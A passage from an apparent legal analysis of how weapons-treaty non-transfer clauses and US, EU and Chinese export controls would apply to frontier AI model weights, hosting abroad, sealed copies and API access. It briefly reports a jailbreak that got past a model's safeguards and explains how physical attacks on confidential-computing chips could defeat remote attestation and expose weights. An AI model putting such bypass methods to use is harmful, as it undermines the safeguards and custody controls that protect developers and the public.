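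However, the treaty also promotes civilian nuclear trade, even though reactors produce plutonium that can be used in bombs. The State Department history cites a forecast that by 1985 the world's reactors would produce enough for 15 to 20 bombs a day. If supplying the source of a weapon's material counted as indirectly transferring the weapon, ordinary reactor sales could breach Article I even though Article IV encourages them.

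Nuclear explosives for civilian work, such as digging canals, were also a real substitute for nuclear weapons, and Brazil and India wanted to keep the right to make them. The treaty covers them because it names "other nuclear explosive devices" alongside weapons. In its April 1967 answers to its allies, reproduced by Colangelo, the United States explained that a peaceful device could be used as a weapon or easily adapted into one. Under those answers, the ban did not cover missiles or aircraft, although Knappstein had objected that a warhead is hardly a weapon without something to carry it. The negotiators thus decided expressly which related items to include, rather than relying on "indirectly" to cover them.

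One could reply that this history shows how much the negotiators cared about what a device could do, whatever people called it. If an AI treaty aimed to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, an interpreter might apply the same reasoning to a model that matched a protected one. This reply has some force, but it does not overcome the wording. Drafters who know that developers can imitate a model can name imitations, so leaving them out would count against the object reading.

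### The same words in other weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 closely follows the NPT. Article III forbids transfer "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly", and separately forbids assisting, encouraging or inducing states, groups of states or international organisations to make or acquire the banned items. The adverbs come before any mention of the items, so they even more clearly describe the act of transfer.

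In reviews of the convention, member states have affirmed that Article III covers recipients at international, national and subnational levels, and have called for controls on direct and indirect transfers. These statements confirm that a private group can be a recipient, but not whether "indirectly" refers to the route, the means or the object of a transfer.

The convention's definitions cover different versions of an item. Article I applies to biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. A toxin made by a new process therefore still counts as a toxin, and does not have to be called an indirect transfer of an older one. Biological agents resemble model weights in that a laboratory can send a sample abroad and keep growing its own stock.

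The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids states to "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone". A separate paragraph forbids assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits. Unlike the NPT's ban on assistance, this one covers help to any recipient. The argument from American help to Britain therefore does not apply here, which leaves only the weaker argument about repetition.

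The chemical convention also uses definitions to extend its scope. It counts precursors, the chemicals from which others are made, as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their types and quantities fit those purposes. It specifically bars passing certain highly restricted chemicals on to a third state. The drafters dealt expressly with precursors and onward transfer even though the main ban already contained the word "indirectly".

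The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, gives the adverbs a wider scope by applying them to encouragement as well. Its parties must refrain from "engaging in, encouraging or authorizing, directly or indirectly" acts including the manufacture, possession or control of nuclear weapons (quoted in Shaker). An AI treaty that attached the adverbs to "assist" or "enable" would cover much more than one that attached them only to "transfer".

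### Consequences for access and outputs

Shaker, Hood, Colangelo and Alberque discuss the phrase only in relation to nuclear weapons, so its consequences for AI models are inferences from their evidence and the treaty texts.

Under the route reading, the phrase has little effect on Case D, in which foreign users query a model through an API, because the weights do not leave the provider. The result would change if the provider sent the weights to a reseller, which then gave them to a foreign customer. Cases F and G, in which a foreign developer trains its own model on the outputs, also fall outside this reading because the developer does not receive the original model.

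Case D is uncertain under the means reading, because the answer depends on which result of delivery matters. If the result that matters is foreigners being able to use the model's abilities, API access may achieve much the same as sending them a copy. If it is their being able to use the model without anyone's permission, API access falls short, because the provider can refuse requests or close the account. Meeker's explanation favours the second view, since it held that "indirectly" did not enlarge "transfer", which still required the weapon or control over it to pass to someone else.

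In Cases F and G, the foreign developer gains independent control, but of its own model rather than the original. The means reading would cover this only if the treaty treated the new model as the same item as the original. The object reading would cover it more easily, if the new model were close enough to the original to count as a substitute. But the object reading could cover too much in Case D, because every answer from a model is in some sense derived from it. Without a limit on what counts as a derivative, a letter translated by the model could be an indirect transfer.

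Even the object reading might not cover Case G, in which the foreign developer uses disguised accounts and the provider has not consented. Article I forbids a state to transfer something, and a victim of deception may not have done so. Egypt argued in March 1966 that the treaty should also cover transfers caused by omission, negligence, carelessness or accident, but the final text does not mention them. Bunn's example of the unguarded house suggests that exposing an item for others to take could still count as a transfer. A provider that knowingly left suspicious accounts open would resemble the owner of that house, but one whose reasonable safeguards had failed would not.

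## Handing over the weights

Case A, the handover of weights to a foreign company, is a transfer under both the movement test and the possession-or-control test, even if the clause omits the word "indirectly". A handover is harder to classify when the developer sends less than a complete working copy.

### What the recipient needs

Of the things a company needs to run a model (weights, architecture, running code and suitable hardware), the weights are the hardest to replace. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave its reasons for restricting them. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or outsiders can work them out with much less effort than training a model takes. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months,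 and without trained weights the rest of the system gives meaningless answers. Holding the weights also makes it easier to remove the developer's safeguards.

Sending the weights is quick by comparison. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which a link carrying 10 gigabits a second can move in about 27 minutes.

Running the model takes more equipment than receiving it. All the weights are normally kept in fast memory, so a recipient using chips with 80 gigabytes each would need 25 of them just to hold the weights, plus more memory for the calculations. This is expensive but takes a small fraction of what training requires, and a company without the chips may be able to rent them. A recipient that cannot yet run the weights has still received them.

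### Giving a copy

The developer in Case A still has its model afterwards, but the dictionary sense of "transfer" that Colangelo mentions allows the sender to keep the original. The clause also needs that sense, because otherwise a developer could supply copies of its model to every government without transferring anything.

The possession-or-control test therefore has to apply to each copy separately. After the handover, the developer has complete control over its own copy but none over the recipient's, so control has passed even though the developer can still switch off the original.

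Copying also makes a transfer difficult to reverse. A company that deletes a set of weights cannot easily prove that it kept no copy, whereas inspectors could check that a state had returned a borrowed bomb. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would be hard to stop a model from spreading further after a single diversion, and that a terrorist group with the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Lending weights therefore differs little from giving them away, unless something stronger than a promise prevents the borrower from keeping a copy.

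Publishing the weights online is an extreme version of Case A, since anyone abroad can download them. Article I of the NPT bans transfer to "any recipient whatsoever", which would include the first person abroad to download the file, even though the developer didn't choose that person. The 2025 American rule exempted published weights because the agency judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The agency also noted that the best open models were then weaker than the best closed ones. The NPT has no such exemption, so an AI treaty that copied its wording would probably forbid the open release of any frontier model.

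### Incomplete, altered and locked copies

A developer might send an early version of the model, a compressed version, or only part of it. Whether any of these counts as a transfer depends partly on what the treaty protects, since "a frontier model" and "the weights of a frontier model" do not cover exactly the same things.

**An early checkpoint.** During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A late one can be almost as capable as the finished model, and a recipient with enough chips and data can continue the training. Handing over a checkpoint meets both the movement test and the possession-or-control test, because the recipient then holds a copy that runs. It is uncertain whether the checkpoint is already a frontier model.

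The 2025 rule shows how a fixed threshold can go wrong. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, and its technical notes give a method for counting them. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with a trillion weights that uses all of them on every token reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A checkpoint saved at 16 trillion tokens has used 9.6 × 10^25 operations and falls just below the threshold.

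The foreign company could then finish the training. The rule counted later training towards the total, so the finished model could come under American control, but by then the company would already have it. Under the NPT's wording, sending the checkpoint would at least look like helping the company's state make a frontier model, which the separate ban on assistance covers.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits instead of 16, the trillion-weight model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and can be sent over the same link in under seven minutes. It also needs fewer chips to run. Rounding the weights usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but the recipient still gets a working model derived directly from the original weights.

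A quantised copy meets both tests unless the treaty identifies a model by its exact file. Such a definition would be easy to evade, because quantising changes nearly every number in the file. For models produced abroad, the 2025 rule expressly included fine-tuned and quantised versions. A treaty would need similar wording, and perhaps an exception for copies compressed so heavily that they have lost the abilities that made the original a frontier model.

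**An adapter.** Instead of changing all the weights, a developer can fine-tune a model by training a small set of additional numbers. In one common method, the original weights form a grid W, and the adapter supplies two much thinner grids, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains about 268 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, the adapter needs about 524,000 numbers for that grid, or 0.2 per cent as many. The adapter cannot generate answers without the base model.

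Sending the adapter alone therefore does not transfer a working model to someone who lacks the base. For someone who already has the base, the adapter completes the altered model. It might add a specialised skill or remove safeguards. Suppose a developer lawfully sends a base model that is not yet at the frontier, and a year later sends an adapter that makes it dangerous. Neither delivery contains a complete frontier model, but the recipient ends up with one. A reader who adopts the means reading of "indirectly" would consider both deliveries together.

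A recipient who has an encrypted copy of the weights but not the key cannot run the model or read the weights. Under the movement test, the transfer happens when the file arrives, at least if the treaty protects the weights in any form. Under the possession-or-control test, delivering the file should not count as a transfer if the recipient has no realistic way to decrypt it, because the recipient cannot use the model.

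A recipient of encrypted weights becomes able to use the model when the sender supplies the key. A typical 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, short enough to read out over the telephone, so a clause that covered only the movement of large files would not apply to this step. Treating delivery of the key as transfer would bring it within the clause.

Developers usually store a large model in several files, or shards. If a 2-terabyte model is divided into 100 equal shards, each contains 20 gigabytes of weights but cannot run as a model on its own. A treaty on "frontier models" would probably not cover the transfer of a single shard, but a treaty on "weights" might.

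A sensible test for transfer is whether the recipient can run the model, or something close to it, once it combines the new delivery with what it already has. The 2025 rule's definition of parameters included "any value learned during training", which is too broad if read literally, since it reaches a shard, an adapter and even a single number copied from the model. Covering only complete sets would be too narrow. A developer could send 100 shards on 100 different days, or hold back one shard that the recipient could perhaps replace with a modest amount of retraining.

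That question fits the possession-or-control test better than the movement test, but in practice a sender may not know what the recipient already holds. Always excusing ignorance would let recipients collect pieces from different suppliers, while never excusing it would mean a developer could breach the rule by sending a harmless fragment. A treaty would have to specify how much the sender must find out before delivery.

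### Electronic transmission in export law

Lawmakers have already had to decide whether export controls should treat sending a file like shipping an object. The first EU-wide controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, were adopted in 1994 and dealt with goods. The regulation that replaced them in 2000 extended the definition of "export" to software and technology sent out of the EU by electronic media, fax or telephone.

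The current EU rules, Regulation 2021/821, define export to include sending software or technology by any electronic means to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, or making it available in electronic form to people outside that territory. A developer that put controlled weights on a server for a foreign customer to download could not avoid this definition by arguing that the customer started the download. Whether an export needs a licence depends largely on whether the item is on the control list.

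American practice is similar. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security has long treated both sending software code abroad and offering it for download there as exports. In the past, it did not treat foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided that they received no code, controlled technology or licence key. The licence key condition supports treating the key to an encrypted model as more than an accessory.

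The act of sending weights is easy to identify, but their legal category is less obvious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that US law defines "technology" as information, "in tangible or intangible form", necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that weights are the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. That makes them easier to control than a model's answers or remote access to it.

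US export rules also split what a treaty might call transfer into several categories, which cover both movement across borders and changes in who holds or uses the technology. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within one foreign country. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Giving weights to a foreign engineer visiting the developer's US office could therefore trigger export rules before any file crosses a border.

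### The creation and removal of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the US export control list for the first time. The new entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless a published model was at least as capable. It also applied to some weights trained abroad with controlled American chips.

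The rule required a licence for every destination, but companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories could receive weights without one if they met security conditions. This exception did not apply in places such as China that faced tighter restrictions. The government would refuse licences for most other recipients by default. The rule also exempted foreign staff of companies based in the United States or the partner countries from the deemed-export requirement for weights. It placed no new restrictions on use through an API.

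The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, Congress's audit office, GAO, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had been rescinded. This contradicts Rozenshtein's account that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

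On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and stated that the government had never enforced it. The new rule also introduced limits on remote computing. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change removed ECCN 4E091.

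The United States had a written control on weights for 22 months without enforcing it. The entry is a useful drafting example, but it provides no evidence of how well such a control works. Nobody had to decide in a contested case whether an adapter was a "parameter" or how to treat a checkpoint just below the threshold.

### How much national law proves about a treaty

Under American and European export law, software and technology can count as exported even if the sender keeps the original or no physical object crosses the border. This is useful evidence of how people ordinarily talk about software and technology, and it supports reading "transfer" in an AI treaty to include electronic copies.

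The support is stronger for the general idea than for the word "transfer". American rules usually call sending something abroad an "export" and give "transfer (in-country)" a narrower technical meaning. A government can define exports broadly in its own law because it can allow many of them without a licence and approve others individually. Article I of the NPT has no licensing procedure, so the same government might object to an equally broad meaning of "transfer" in a treaty that bans transfers outright.

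An interpreter can infer little about that meaning from the removal of ECCN 4E091. The US government dropped a licence requirement that it considered bad policy. That doesn't imply that sending weights abroad is not an export, since governments allow many exports without a licence.

ECCN 4E091 also could not count as subsequent practice under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, because it was introduced and withdrawn before any AI treaty with a non-transfer clause was in force. At most, it could form part of the background to a future treaty's text, if the negotiators knew about it and used it as a model.

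Laws passed after such a treaty would be better evidence, provided every party defined the transfer of weights in the same way. If only two of ten parties did, their laws would mainly show how those two governments understood their obligations, or perhaps that they had chosen to do more than the treaty required. Silence from the other eight would prove little if they had not known of those laws. Hood makes the same objection to relying on the American answers of 1967.

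One party's law cannot bind the others, and under Article 27 a party cannot escape its treaty obligations by changing its own law. If the United States had joined a treaty that clearly banned sending frontier weights abroad before it removed ECCN 4E091, an American company that later delivered weights to a foreign buyer could still have put the country in breach. The same would apply to China if it joined such a treaty and later abandoned its draft limits on exporting weights.

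## Hosting a model abroad or on a customer's machines

A developer can put a model's weights in another country and still keep some control over them. In Case B, it runs the model in its own data centre abroad. In Case C, it installs a sealed copy on a foreign customer's machines, so the customer can run the model but cannot read the weights. Companies have ordinary reasons for doing both. Users get faster responses from a nearby data centre, and a bank or government department may refuse to send confidential records to servers in another country.

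### Degrees of custody

Someone who holds an ordinary copy of the weights can run, read, copy and delete it. Hosting can divide these powers among the developer, the customer and the company that owns the building.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who holds the decryption keys | Who on site can read or copy the weights | Who can switch the copy off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre abroad (Case B) | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff | Developer |
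| Servers rented from a foreign cloud company | Cloud company | Developer | Developer's staff, and the cloud company unless the hardware prevents it | Both |
| Sealed copy that needs regular renewal (Case C) | Customer | Developer | Nobody, if the seal holds | Both |
| Sealed copy that works offline indefinitely (Case C) | Customer | Nobody outside the protected chip | Nobody, if the seal holds | Customer |
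| Ordinary copy (Case A) | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Ownership of the machines is the weakest guide to custody. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the US government never enforced, dealt with cloud companies that helped foreign-headquartered firms train controlled models. The agency worried that the customer would later send the weights abroad. It told the cloud company to ask about the customer's plans, because a company that helped with an unlicensed export could share the blame. The agency assumed that the customer would decide where the weights went, although the cloud company owned every machine.

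The power to copy matters most, because a customer who can extract the weights can keep running the model without the developer's keys and ignore its off switch. An off switch also gives the developer little control if it depends on the customer's cooperation. A contract that obliges the customer to delete the model on request gives the developer a legal claim, but the customer still decides whether the model runs.

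### How a sealed copy works

Encrypting a model's weights protects them in storage and on the way to the customer. But a processor cannot ordinarily compute with encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them before it runs the model. On a normal server, an administrator could then read them from memory.

Confidential computing is one way to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected region of memory for one program, encrypts its contents, and keeps the key inside the chip. The operating system and the administrator can start or stop the program but cannot see its data. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so these need a similar protected mode and an encrypted link to the main processor.

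The developer still has to know that the distant machine really works this way before it sends the key to the weights. Remote attestation is supposed to prove it:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. The customer's server loads the developer's program into the protected region. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, which would change if anyone altered the code.
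3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys inside the region. It keeps the private key there and gives out the public one.
4. The developer sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the program's fingerprint, the new public key and details of the chip's own software. The random number stops the customer from sending an old report again.
5. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
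6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key. Only the program in the protected region can open it.
7. The program decrypts the weights and starts to answer requests. The customer sees the requests and the answers.

The developer can also build an off switch into the program, for example by making it stop unless it receives a new signed permission every 24 hours. If the program has a clock the customer cannot set back, a customer who disconnected the server could run it only until the last permission expired. Without an expiry time, an offline copy could run for as long as the hardware lasted.

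Attestation identifies the program and the chip, but does not by itself show a treaty inspector which country the chip is in or who has physical access to it. It also does not prove that the developer's program has no errors that could leak the weights.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. Manufacturers designed these protections mainly against hostile software and dishonest administrators, and generally do not promise to stop someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. In 2025 several academic teams used inexpensive equipment of this kind to extract secrets from protected regions on widely used server processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Anyone with such a signing key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the developer would then send it the key that decrypts the weights.

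This weakness affects Case C much more than Case B, because the customer in Case C keeps the server on its own premises. Locked cages, cameras and on-site guards would make tampering harder, but they would also make the customer's server room more like the developer's data centre. If the seal fails once, Case C becomes Case A, and the developer may never find out.

### Cases B and C under the two tests

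The model in Case B has crossed a border but remains in its owner's possession and control, like an American bomb stationed in Europe. Hosting it abroad is therefore a transfer only if crossing a border is enough. Possession is less clear if the owner rents the servers, because a cloud company that could read the weights from memory would have a form of technical possession even if it never did so.

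Case C meets the movement test however a treaty defines movement, because the file crosses a border and passes to another company. The possession-or-control test is harder to apply. The customer physically holds an encrypted file, which is useful only because the customer can run it. The customer also decides which employees use the model and for what. But it cannot copy the weights, retrain them or, in the version with renewals, keep the model running against the developer's wishes.

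President Johnson's 1966 standard, which was whether a nuclear power had to concur in each decision to fire, helps separate the two versions of Case C. If the sealed copy works offline indefinitely, the developer has no say after installation, so control over that copy has passed to the customer, even though the customer cannot read the weights.

If the copy needs renewing every day, the developer does approve its use, but a whole day at a time. A model that answers ten requests a second gives 864,000 answers on a single renewal. A nuclear power that let an ally fire at will for 24 hours would hardly have kept control of its weapons. The comparison is somewhat too harsh, because most single answers do little harm and the developer can stop the rest. On balance, a sealed copy with short renewal periods is closer to remote use than to a handover, as long as the seal holds. A treaty that relied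 on this distinction would need a technical standard for the seal and a maximum renewal period.

### Seizure by the host state

Suppose the host state's police take over the data centre in Case B. If the machines lose power, the decrypted weights disappear from memory and only encrypted files remain. If the police keep the machines running, they have time to extract the weights. A government has better laboratories for this than a university team, and it could also order the developer's local staff to hand over their passwords.

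Under a movement test that looks only at borders, the developer had already transferred the model when it sent the weights abroad, so the seizure makes no difference. Under the possession-or-control test, neither possession nor control passed until the police seized the weights. It is then hard to say that anyone *made* a transfer, because neither the developer nor its government gave the model away. The host state might still be in breach if the treaty copied Article II of the NPT, which forbids a state without nuclear weapons to "otherwise acquire" them.

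George Bunn's example of a bomb left in an unguarded house suggests one way to hold the developer's state responsible. A government that allowed unencrypted weights to be stored in a country known for seizing foreign property has arguably left them for others to take. The argument is much weaker if the developer kept the encryption keys at home and the host state broke a well-designed seal.

The risk of seizure is the best argument for the movement test. Under the possession-or-control test, a developer may host a model where another government could seize it, and the clause applies only when it is too late to get the weights back. The movement test would prevent this, but it would also ban every foreign data centre that runs a frontier model, including those in friendly countries that would never seize one.

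A host state could also gain some control over who uses the model without taking custody of the weights, by ordering the developer to serve its ministries or to cut off a neighbouring country. The same argument arises over a NATO host's veto on launching American bombs from its territory, though an order to serve someone gives the host more control than a power to refuse.

### A change of owner after installation

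A company or data centre can be sold without its servers moving. A firm in a third country might buy the customer in Case C, or the developer in Case B might sell its foreign data centre with the model still running there. Either sale would be a new transfer under the possession-or-control test, because different people would then decide how the model is used, but not under the movement test, because the model stays in the same place.

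The seller of the company may not be bound by the treaty, and the developer may have had no part in the sale. Regular renewals would help, because a treaty can treat each renewal the developer makes knowing about the new owner as a new act by the developer. If the copy works offline indefinitely, the developer's last act was the original installation.

A foreign buyer could also gain control of a model's weights by buying the developer, even if the weights stay in the developer's home country. The case of Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user), shows how a government may react. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong (荣), 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*. That December, the US company Meta announced it would buy Manus for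 $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said it was independent again.

China stopped that sale through its review of foreign investment rather than its controls on technology exports. Rong thinks the case encouraged the government to tighten its export controls as well.

### China's Announcement No. 48

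On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, but they can apply for a licence to export restricted ones.

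Under the draft, as Rong reports it, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three thresholds:

- Training used at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters (a count that consists mostly of its weights).
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model of any size can also fall under the controls because of the data it was trained on. A model that was trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and provides services would be restricted, and one trained on the more sensitive "core data" would be prohibited.

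The compute and size thresholds cover different models. At six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token reaches 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. One that used 50 billion of its 2 trillion would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach the same total, so the size threshold would almost certainly apply first.

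According to Rong, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft's exemption for technology that is already public covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

The announcement also created a duty that took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any of the listed technologies. Registration covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October, and applies in these situations:

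- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry has issued a notice requiring registration.

The company has to state who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the export is worth. It must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

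In answers to reporters published the same day, the Ministry of Commerce said the final catalogue's treatment of hosting would depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. Deploying a restricted model locally abroad therefore counts as a technology export. Where the risk is relatively controllable, as when a company uses its own overseas cloud, the export may qualify for an automatic licence. Providing a restricted model through an API, an app, a web page or software as a service (a finished program that customers use online) does not count as exporting the model's technology, and neither does light deployment on a user's own device.

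The ministry said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented it as part of China's competition with Washington.

The public could comment until 15 November. As of 5 December 2026, the two ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue, so the thresholds are still in draft and the registration duty still applies. Companies have meanwhile kept releasing models. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an October commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), a 21 November article in the *People's Daily* (人民日报), reported that Moonshot AI had recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world.

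### The principle behind the ministry's answers

The ministry mainly applies a movement test, and uses control to decide how strictly to treat each movement. Case B is an export because a copy leaves China, but it can qualify for an automatic licence because the developer keeps control of the copy. Case C is also an export, and would normally need an ordinary licence. API use is not an export, since the model stays where it is. According to Mayer Brown, the US Commerce Department took the opposite view in June 2026, asserting that providing access to a model is itself an export.

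China's rules can be this broad because officials can approve most exports quickly. The ministry says that companies with automatic licences can export almost as soon as they apply. A treaty that banned transfer outright and used the ministry's definition would prohibit Case B, which China intends to allow.

The registration duty applies when a foreign entity gains control of technology in China, even if nothing crosses the border. Chinese officials thus use a control test for changes of ownership, which a movement test would miss. An AI treaty could combine the two tests in the same way.

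The answer on light deployment to a device is the hardest to reconcile with the principle, because a copy of a model does leave China and end up on a foreigner's phone or laptop. The ministry may regard the small model as a product of the restricted technology rather than the technology itself, since it also says the controls don't cover products made with listed technologies. It has not said how small a model must be to qualify, so a compressed version of a restricted model running on a powerful workstation might or might not be exempt.

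In its answers, the ministry also does not distinguish a sealed copy from one the customer can read. Its only example is a company's own cloud, though a developer could argue that good encryption makes the risk "relatively controllable" and that Case C deserves an automatic licence too. It is also unclear whether the example covers rented servers. Elsewhere in the answers, the ministry offers automatic licences for overseas computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate themselves, which suggests that renting space from a foreign cloud company might not be enough.

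The rules for the interim period are even less clear. The ministry's answer about local deployment describes the rules once the catalogue takes effect, while the current registration duty applies to transfers of ownership, licences and changes of control. A developer that sends weights to a data centre run by its own foreign subsidiary may have licensed them for use abroad, or may only have moved them within the company. 玉渊谭天 reported that companies that had commented on an earlier draft were now more concerned with whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

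A model installed abroad could later enter the top ten, or drop out as rivals improved, without any change to its weights. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but it is still unclear whether renewing a sealed copy counts as a new export, to be judged by the model's rank on the renewal date.

The ministry's assurance about API access covers only restricted models. If the test is whether technology leaves China, serving a *prohibited* model to foreign users from servers in China should not count as an export either. But the draft defines prohibited models partly as those that provide services after training on core data, so officials may be worried about the service as well as the weights.

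## Use and fine-tuning through an API

In Case D, foreign users send requests to a model whose weights stay on the provider's servers in its home country. China's Ministry of Commerce has said that serving a restricted model this way does not export its technology. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop giving foreigners access to its two most powerful models.

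### The Commerce letters of June 2026

The order arrived on 12 June in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. US rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign.

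Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. The letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. But Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

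The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never before on this scale.

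The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously explains why the requirement also covered Canadians and Germans. The department did not rely on ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights that was still formally in effect.

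On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It made no exemptions for Fable 5. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

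### No ruling on the legal question

The withdrawal also ended the only known lawsuit over the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that the company dropped the case after access returned. The court therefore never decided whether access to a model is an export.

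The department has not given up its claim. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" and that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit that dissemination, S&P Global (2026) reported. In a letter of 3 August released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked which legal powers the administration would use to restrict access to models, and whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States.

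In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, four members of the House also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily need the same interagency review as a licence. His statement answers the procedural objection, but not the question of whether using a model remotely exports it.

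### The case that access is not an export

For users abroad, the main evidence is three advisory opinions that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2009 opinion concluded that renting out computing power through a grid or cloud fell outside the export regulations, and the bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. Mayer Brown reads the three opinions to mean that remote access to cloud software is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Companies had relied on the opinions for years, and all three were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

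The bureau wrote these opinions long before frontier models existed, but its reasoning fits these models well. Someone in Paris who asks Fable 5 to check a contract receives a few paragraphs of text, but not the weights or the code that runs them.

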